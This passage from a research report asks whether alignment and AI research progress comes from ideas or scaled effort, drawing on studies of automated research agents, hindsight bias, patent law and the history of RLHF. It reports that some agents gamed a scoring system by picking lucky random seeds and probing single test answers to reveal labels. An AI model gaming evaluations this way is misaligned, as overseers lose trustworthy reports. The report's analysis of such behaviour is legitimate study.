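| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
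|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| **Excitement** | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| **Overall** | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but we can't be confident that they ended up worse. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas were significantly better on most measures. But reviews of the same paper aren't independent, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The participants also spent about 20% longer on the human ideas, which may have helped those ideas a little.

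Part of the fall came from impractical plans. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluation, such as by native speakers of several languages, but the participants used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions. A bigger reason seems to be that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work, while the second group could see whether it had.

Scores before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, so much of the benefit of the 103 hours was learning which ideas were good. The study probably understates how much effort can improve an idea, because participants had to keep the method fixed, while researchers normally change an idea when the first results disappoint them. The AI ideas also came from a model that is now far out of date, so their scores provide little evidence about current systems.

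### Nine agents and a performance gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. The agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered,

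PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's score, c is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers, and s is its score when it learns from the weak teacher. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model could get 80%. A method that takes the strong model to 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose ideas, run experiments and submit predictions for scoring, and they all shared their findings and code. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days and 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

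It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from effort. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 110 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. But the agents could also invent methods, whereas the researchers were tuning existing ones.

| | About 110 hours of human work | 800 hours of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuning four known methods** | 23% | Not tried |
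| **Free to invent methods** | Not tried | 97% |

We would need results for the other two cells to do the same calculation as for the invented scores at the start of this report. We don't know whether 800 hours of tuning would have reached 30% or 90%.

Wen and colleagues did vary one kind of idea separately. In the main experiment, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to inspect a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. They also ran a team of nine agents without directions, which soon settled on a few similar approaches, mostly *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that this team still reached almost three times the human result, or a little under 69%.

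The short directions that people gave one team therefore seem to have added at least 28 percentage points. The team without directions also produced plenty of ideas but did much worse, which seems to count against Anthropic's suggestion that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Some of the gap may be luck, however, because there was only one team of each kind and agents that share their findings aren't independent.

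The 97% is probably also a little too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and some exploited this by training the same model from many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score highest, or by changing the answer to a single test question and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but even honest researchers will overestimate a method if they choose it by its score on the same test they use to evaluate it.

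Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging answers to mathematics problems and 47% on computer code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse on code. The researchers adjusted the settings for the new tasks but did not change the methods themselves, so the agents had found at least one method that was useful beyond the original task.

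When Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original task. We therefore can't tell from this trial how the method that recovered 97% would have done. The method they tried relied on drawing out the larger model's existing ability to distinguish better replies from worse ones, and Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to do this.

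### Thirty human ideas

A second experiment, in August 2026, compared agents with people who were also free to invent. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

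Each team started with a survey, written by other AI agents, of published methods. An agent would propose a way to train a small open model, test it with about 30 minutes of computing, see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests and measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on any one of the tests or damaged the model's general abilities.

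For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and knew which tests would be used to evaluate it. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't fix even small mistakes, which could easily lead to a score of zero under this scoring rule. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities. Someone who had seen the first result might have repaired the method in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

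In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for ways to train a small language model faster and ran its ideas automatically. When GPT-5 was given the results of its earlier ideas, it found significantly better ones than when it produced the same number without feedback.

They also compared AI systems with people who could iterate, the volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun. In ten rounds of search, the best system cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. Newer models have come much closer to that record, but a single untested idea is still a poor measure of what people can do.

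The agents also had far more attempts. Each of their winning methods was the best of roughly 150, while people submitted about four ideas per failure. If the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of four would typically be about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents would then usually win even without learning from their results. Some of their lead would also be noise, because a method can rank first partly through a lucky score.

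The later attempts may not have added much real safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the longer version of the study, compares methods from different parts of the rankings in an automated audit, where another AI system tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. For *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the median method produced an improvement of 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle. The comparison covered only four methods for each of two failures, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from finding a reasonable approach, and less from the long search for the best one.

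### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates ideas from effort much better. They started 30 new runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could see their results and try again. The agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then modify or eventually abandon it. The two groups did about equally well.

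In this experiment, one more human idea added little to what the agents already had. But both groups had read the same survey of human research, so we can't infer how they would have done without human ideas. Even an important idea would add little if the survey already covered it.

For example, the best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. They also cited some of the same papers. An agent given the human idea would have started with a proposal close to the one agents found without it.

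Removing the survey tests more directly how much the agents relied on earlier ideas. Chen and colleagues tried this for sycophancy, with internet access switched off. The agents closed 29.4% of the distance to perfect behaviour with the survey and 20.7% without it. But there was only one run of each kind, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than this 8.7-point gap. The agents had also learned a great deal about machine learning in training, and removing the survey doesn't remove that knowledge.

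### Why diversity helped in only one study

Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions helped a great deal, but Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. Across the ten failures in Chen's study, the agents' ideas became slightly less varied while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall, regardless of diversity.

A more convincing test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Teams of five got no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but well within the margin of error. The teams with five ideas started with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, teams of all three kinds were using mostly one type of method.

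So this experiment tested a varied start, whereas the directions in the April study kept the agents apart for much longer. Wen and colleagues gave vague directions and left the agents to work out the details, while Chen and colleagues gave complete proposals. In preliminary work, Wen and colleagues had tried handing out specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance, but these did much worse than vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and they tended to resemble one another.

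The most important difference may be how good the agents' favourite approach was. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach with support in the literature. If the approach that everyone tries first is a good one, sending some agents to try others wastes their time. In the April study, the agents that were not given directions converged on self-training and got stuck, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

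Chen and colleagues also pushed the agents to be original by rejecting any proposal an AI judge found too predictable. For power seeking, the resulting method scored about as well as the usual one and did far better in the audit. For sycophancy, it scored higher than the usual method but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the original model. Each result again comes from a single run.

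An experiment could settle the question by giving many teams the same problem and randomly assigning some of them separate research directions that they must keep to throughout. Half of each group could also get a survey of the literature. If the directions helped only the teams without a survey, they probably did so by supplying knowledge that the other teams got from the survey.

### Did effort replace ideas?

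The agents did use ideas. One method in the April study, which recovered 93% of the gap, took a signal of which answers were true from inside the strong model and used it to choose training examples. It then made small random changes to the model and kept those that made its answers more consistent. The idea came from the search, as with the 200 candidate methods, but nobody could reproduce it from the instruction to "try harder".

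Effort would have replaced ideas if enough work on a poor approach had matched the results of a better one. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this by restricting which training methods the agents could use to reduce sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Distance to perfect behaviour closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, from public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers, from any permitted data | 4.5% |
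| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In the third row, the agents could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gave to different answers. Allowing this one technique raised the result from 4.5% to 18.7%. The agents in the second row proposed the most methods but still finished last, so more searching apparently couldn't make up for the missing technique.

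Each row is a single run, and repeated runs can differ by more than nine points, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. The gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is less likely to be chance. But the missing technique was already in the literature, so the unrestricted agents only had to recognise that it was useful. The result doesn't show whether they could have invented it.

Both alignment experiments therefore support the view that researcher time limits progress, but only on problems that already have a good measure of success. Anthropic says its researchers deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues relied on tests that people had spent years developing, and had to combine several for each failure.

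A team that worked on only one test of prompt injection closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that test. Its winning method closed 2.0% of the distance on a second test of the same failure, and on a third it made the model easier to fool (−11.9%). Three teams of eight agents working on jailbreaks also improved on the test they were given but made almost no average progress on the others. These teams had plenty of labour and methods to try, but they could not tell from their scores which methods had fixed the problem.

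## How much does knowing the outcome distort the judgment?

Researchers can repeat a search for alignment methods with different starting ideas, but nobody can repeat the invention of the transistor. To classify an advance like that, somebody has to judge how hard the idea was to find, and that person already knows what it was. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once we know it. (Project Hindsight, the study of weapons research, shares the name only by coincidence.)

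### Experiments on hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students were not told how the event ended. Others read an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, though for most of them this was false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the description. The table shows the average estimates for the war.

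| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 34% | 57% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21% | 38% |
| **Stalemate without a peace settlement** | 32% | 48% |
| **Stalemate with a peace settlement** | 12% | 27% |

The effects for this event were larger than most. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

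Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they didn't. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, so the instruction removed only about 15% of the effect, and that reduction could have been chance. In a third, students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of students who didn't, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Historians do something similar when they decide what was obvious to a discoverer's rivals.

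People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes another study, done around President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the events that hadn't. A researcher who says "we always expected that method to work" may be making the same mistake.

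Later studies suggest that the bias is real but modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (r = 0.17), which varied with how familiar people were with the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than do about 65% of people who don't know it.

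FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of the 1975 paper. One, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people, succeeded, and the other two failed. Given the much larger body of related studies, the failures are a better reason to doubt the exact figure of 10.8 points than to doubt that the bias exists.

### Credit can shift either way

Knowing the outcome can distort the judgment in either direction. An idea looks obvious once everybody knows it, so a judge may conclude that the advance only took work. The Chinchilla rule, that a language model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion, sounds like common sense today, which makes it easy to give all the credit to the 400 training runs. But a judge who reads an account of a success that leaves out the failed attempts may give all the credit to the idea.

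Fischhoff's experiments provide some evidence for this second kind of error too, because the outcome changed which facts the students thought were important. One such fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won the war rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, historians who know which approach worked may see the steps towards it as important and the abandoned approaches as irrelevant. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

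Suppose a team spent 12 months finding an approach and another 12 months testing 30 versions of it. A judge who thinks any competent person would have found the approach in a month will attribute 12 months out of 13, or 92%, to testing. A judge who reads only about the version that worked, and assumes testing took a month, will attribute 92% to finding the approach. A judge who makes both mistakes will correctly split the credit evenly, but will think the two-year project should have taken two months. Correcting only one mistake would make this judge's split less accurate, so reducing hindsight bias could make attributions worse unless someone also finds out about the failed attempts.

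Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts should sometimes take outcomes into account, because a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. Likewise, an idea's success is good evidence that it was sound, but much weaker evidence that people at the time could easily have thought of it or had any reason to believe in it.

### What patent judges have to decide

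Courts have had to make a similar judgment since the middle of the nineteenth century. An invention must be new and useful to be patented in the United States. *A Nonobvious Comparison*, by the law professor Gregory Mandel, explains that it must also not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field when the inventor applied. Patent examiners and judges apply this test to hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

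For a while, judges seemed to want evidence of insight. In a 1941 case about a cigarette lighter for cars, the Supreme Court wrote that a new device must reveal a "flash of creative genius" to deserve a patent. Congress abandoned that standard in the Patent Act of 1952. Under the new rule, which the Court quoted in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), patentability "shall not be negatived by the manner in which the invention was made". An inventor who tests hundreds of materials can therefore get a patent on the same terms as one who has a sudden insight. A patent is some evidence that an ordinary researcher would not have reached the result easily, but it doesn't show whether the inventor got there by insight or by effort.

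In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, Mandel thinks judges should distinguish three ways an invention can be non-obvious. Nobody had thought of anything like the Post-it note, but it was easy to make once somebody had. An HIV vaccine is an obvious goal, and the difficulty is finding a way to make one. With the light bulb, even the possible means were obvious, but nobody could tell which filament would last. In this report's terms, the Post-it note is the clearest case of an idea and the filament the clearest case of scaled effort, but all three kinds of invention can qualify for a patent.

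Courts have also changed how they treat cases like the filament. In the earlier example of 200 candidate methods, of which one works, testing them is obvious, but each has only a 0.5% chance of success. Mandel explains that the Federal Circuit, which hears most patent appeals, used to treat an invention that was "obvious to try" as obvious only if a skilled person would also have had a reasonable expectation of success. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that being obvious to try could itself indicate that an invention was obvious.

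### Evidence from before the invention

Because obviousness is hard to judge directly, courts also accept indirect evidence. UNCTAD's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020) summarises the framework from the 1966 case. A court first establishes what people in the field already knew, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. It may then consider whether the invention sold well, whether it met a long-felt need, and whether others had tried to meet that need and failed.

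Long-felt need has the same weakness as a discovery lag, because people may have been waiting for a component rather than an idea. The failure of others is better evidence, especially if they had the same components, as with the inventors who kept designing four-wheeled carriages before the bicycle. Commercial success seems the least useful of the three, since price or advertising can also make a product sell well.

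The Federal Circuit had also developed a rule to combat hindsight. According to *Obviousness* (2007), a comment on the KSR case, judges needed evidence of some "teaching", suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine existing pieces of knowledge before they could find an invention obvious. In KSR, the Supreme Court objected to how rigidly the Federal Circuit had applied this rule. *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) found that courts judged substantially more inventions obvious after the decision, but Mandel had reported in 2016 that the courts had moved back towards their earlier pattern. Much of the change must have come from the judges, since inventions are unlikely to have become more obvious in 2007 and then less so.

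Neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious", which is part of the trouble. Mandel suggests asking how probable the invention would have been for a person of ordinary skill working on the problem. The advantage is that one could try to estimate this probability by giving the problem to skilled people who don't know the answer.

### Mandel's mock jurors

Mandel ran a version of that experiment with mock jurors, using a scenario based on a real patent dispute. The jurors read about an inventor's problem and what people in the field already knew. The control group read nothing more, while the other group read one additional sentence that revealed the invention. Mandel chose simple inventions whose obviousness was open to dispute.

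| Invention | Called it obvious without knowing it | Called it obvious after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| **A baseball for teaching players** | 34% | 71% |
| **A fishing lure** | 23% | 54% |

These effects are much larger than we would expect from the general research on hindsight, possibly because the two groups answered slightly different questions. A juror who doesn't know the invention can only judge whether the problem had some obvious solution, while one who does can see that this particular solution is simple. If the jurors' opinions followed a bell curve, the average hindsight shift of 0.39 standard deviations would have raised 34% only to about 49%, and 23% to about 36%. But even that shift would have changed the verdict of about one juror in seven, so a modest bias can produce many errors when people sort borderline cases into two categories.

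Mandel also tested the legal remedies. Explicit warnings in the jury instructions did not significantly reduce the bias, nor did the framework from *Graham* or the rule that required a suggestion. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) adds that evidence such as long-felt need did not eliminate it either. A patent lawyer's summary, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), reports that jurors who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who called it obvious without that knowledge. It also reports that judges are about as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less.

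Expertise may fail to help because it makes other people's ignorance harder to imagine. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them. Listeners recognised 3%. An alignment researcher who has used a technique for years is in much the same position when judging whether somebody in 2017 would have thought of it.

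### Remedies that might work

In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel proposes dividing the decision in two, so that people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is. This removes the cause of the bias instead of asking people to resist it. But it is much easier with a fishing lure than with a famous research result, because anyone competent to judge the result has usually heard of it. Whoever prepares the file also knows the outcome, and may include three earlier papers that point to the answer and leave out thirty that point elsewhere. A fixed rule for selecting papers would help, such as including every paper on the topic from the previous three years.

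Recorded predictions avoid both problems, but only for advances that haven't happened yet. Someone could survey 20 researchers while a problem is still open and have each list the five approaches they would try. If 12 of them list the approach that eventually works, the idea was not scarce. If none does, many others in the field may still have had it. Even if 14% of researchers would have listed the approach, which is 42 people in a field of 300, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 20 would. The survey should also cover problems that may never be solved, because otherwise someone will have to choose the interesting predictions after the outcomes are known.

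An easier remedy is to ask judges to list reasons why things might have turned out differently. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* explains that the size of the bias depends on how easily other outcomes come to mind, as well as on what they are. A short list is therefore probably better than a long one, since a judge who struggles to think of a tenth reason may decide that the outcome was inevitable. For a research advance, I expect it would be more useful to ask for a rival approach that looked promising at the time and an attempt that failed. The rival approach makes the idea look less obvious, and the failed attempt helps the judge count some of the effort that would otherwise be overlooked.

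### Could a language model be the judge?

It is hard to find people who understand AI research but have never heard of its main results. A language model trained only on old text might be able to replace them. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, and suggests later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, as possible tests.

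One could describe a problem to such a model 1,000 times and count how often it proposes the idea that worked. If it did so 30 times, the chance per attempt would be 3%, and 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of producing the idea at least once. That is close to the probability Mandel wants judges to estimate. The calculation also shows how much additional attempts could make up for an idea being rare.

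The model is an imperfect substitute for a scientist of 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a conversation with a model like talkie doesn't establish what people of the period believed. If talkie never proposes a helicopter, it may be bad at engineering. Success is also suspect unless the training text is free of later material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

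For recent advances, one could use a model released before the advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends relying on the release date, because developers' stated cut-off dates can be wrong by a few months. However, most models from before the important alignment advances were poor at research. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, instead trained new models on text with strict cut-off dates, and treat their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. Similarly, if such a model found an idea, we would know the idea was findable, but we would learn little if it didn't.

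Telling a current model to pretend that it is 2017 doesn't work, though it would be far easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events before their training ended and some about later events. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups of questions. Fischhoff's students did worse, although the measures aren't really comparable. The models' written reasoning usually contained no forbidden facts, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that asking GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of facts it claimed to know from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

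Disguising the case can expose this kind of recall, which can easily be mistaken for judgment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted a scientific problem, as Einstein's did with Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them.

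### How predictable are research results?

Models may be better used to measure how foreseeable research results are in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts to predict which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right for 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Every pair included at least one idea published after the model's stated cut-off date.

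The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the gap between them and the model was seven answers out of 45. Still, the result is a reason to doubt anyone who says that a winning method was clearly better from the start. It also fits the earlier finding that reviewers' scores for untried ideas only weakly predicted how the ideas would turn out. But it concerns whether people can tell that an idea will work, not whether they can think of it. If many people can think of an idea but nobody can tell that it will work, what's missing is testing, and more effort would have produced the advance sooner.

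Models can be poor judges of ideas even when they don't know the outcome. *HindSight* (2026) scored 200 AI-generated research ideas by how closely they resembled papers that researchers published later. Ideas that a language model had rated as more novel tended to score lower. This may be partly because the scoring method penalises ideas that nobody has followed up yet, but the result is still a reason not to let a model decide which past ideas were original.

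How foreseeable a result is also depends on what the forecaster has seen. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models and tested how well Claude Opus 5 could predict the results of experiments it had not seen. The score measured how closely the model's predicted ranking matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. In one set of experiments, the model scored 0.62 using general knowledge and 0.90 when it could read the records of 320 earlier experiments. Letting it reason for longer without the records made little difference.

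A laboratory with its own records of 320 earlier experiments might choose a successful method on its first try. To an outsider who has read only the published paper, the choice would look like insight rather than the result of those experiments. So before asking whether an advance was obvious to a competent researcher, we have to decide whether to assume that researcher had access to the laboratory's records.

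## How do the methods classify three alignment advances?

Learning from human preferences trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly much more widely. All three advances are well known, and their histories are detailed enough to try five of the methods on them. The verdicts are this report's judgments, and others could reach different ones from the same evidence.

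The five tests are who else was close to the advance, how long it took once it was feasible, what earlier work it came from, what the participants say, and how many resources it takes to repeat. The verdict is *idea* or *effort*, whichever the field seems mainly to have lacked, or *undecided* if the evidence fits both or is missing.

### Learning from human preferences in 2017

Programmers normally train a reinforcement learning system by writing a formula for its reward, which is hard to do for a task like scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system practises to get a high predicted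 reward. People keep comparing new clips as the system improves.

The reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, the person should choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made.

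With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Training a system to play an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. These figures leave out the researchers' time and failed runs, so we don't know what the advance itself cost.

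Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had tried it on much simpler problems. They described their key contribution as scaling it up, so judging the work by its ancestry classifies it as effort. But scaling up took some smaller ideas. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. They also found that the method worked badly if they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. A system trained that way to play Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

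The short delay also suggests that the advance came from scaled effort. The basic approach was published by 2012, but the reinforcement learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used date from 2015 and 2016, so the advance came within about two years of the last components it needed.

It is harder to say who else would have done it. *GPT-2 Preference Learning* lists several other projects from 2017 to 2019 in which systems learned rewards or preferences from people. But OpenAI and DeepMind, probably the best placed to compete, wrote both the 2017 paper and its 2018 sequel together. The sequel was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues. We can't tell whether either company would have succeeded alone, so the verdict on rivals is undecided.

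Paul Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. If he remembers correctly, they could have looked up the method but didn't know that a few hours of judgments would be enough. Somebody had to try it to find that out, but trying it took few resources, so his account supports classifying the advance as an idea.

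We can't tell from the effort of repeating the work whether the advance came from an idea or from scaled effort. Matthew Rahtz repeated the work alone as a side project, which he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on computing, 34 times the computing cost of one Atari run. He spent most of his time debugging, including a couple of months on a mistake in how his program scaled the rewards and images, which a member of the original team might have spotted in an afternoon. We don't know how much of the eight months was avoidable or how long the original work took.

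### From Atari to InstructGPT

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 he and a colleague built a prototype with an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to have a proper version by mid-2018. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first project in 2019, after building a lot of software for it.

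Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked answers from the resulting models, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get a high predicted reward. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively.

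The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Training the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI's researchers had the idea, a plan and a prototype nearly five years before InstructGPT, and were waiting for better language models and for the work to get done. The delay and Christiano's account both suggest that InstructGPT came from scaled effort rather than a new idea. InstructGPT's ancestry suggests the same, since Ouyang and colleagues call their work a direct application of the existing method.

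InstructGPT was also hard to repeat. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives three reasons why open-source developers struggled to reproduce OpenAI's system, even though the idea was public. Small software details can make training unstable, and the models are difficult to evaluate and take a long time to train. A checklist can help with the details, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* provides one for OpenAI's earlier work. But even a team with a perfect checklist would still have to train and evaluate the models, so this method classifies InstructGPT as effort.

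### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano and his critics have argued about whether OpenAI's work on human feedback sped up AI progress much. Christiano thinks it had little effect, because other companies would have adopted the method once it mattered commercially, and because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He made a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

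Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed more of that success to the chat format, easy public access and how little attention people had paid to earlier progress.

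Habryka also looked for companies that had built such a system independently and found almost none. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI by then. Christiano's main candidate for a replacement was John Schulman. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have refused if somebody had persuaded him that the work would speed up commercial AI.

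The disagreement depends partly on what would count as a replacement. Ouyang and colleagues found that, about 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model that only imitated good answers. Versions of GPT-3 that they trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks with instructions, did slightly worse than the imitation model. So other methods could have produced an assistant, but a worse one. Habryka thinks the difference was commercially decisive. As evidence he cites the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

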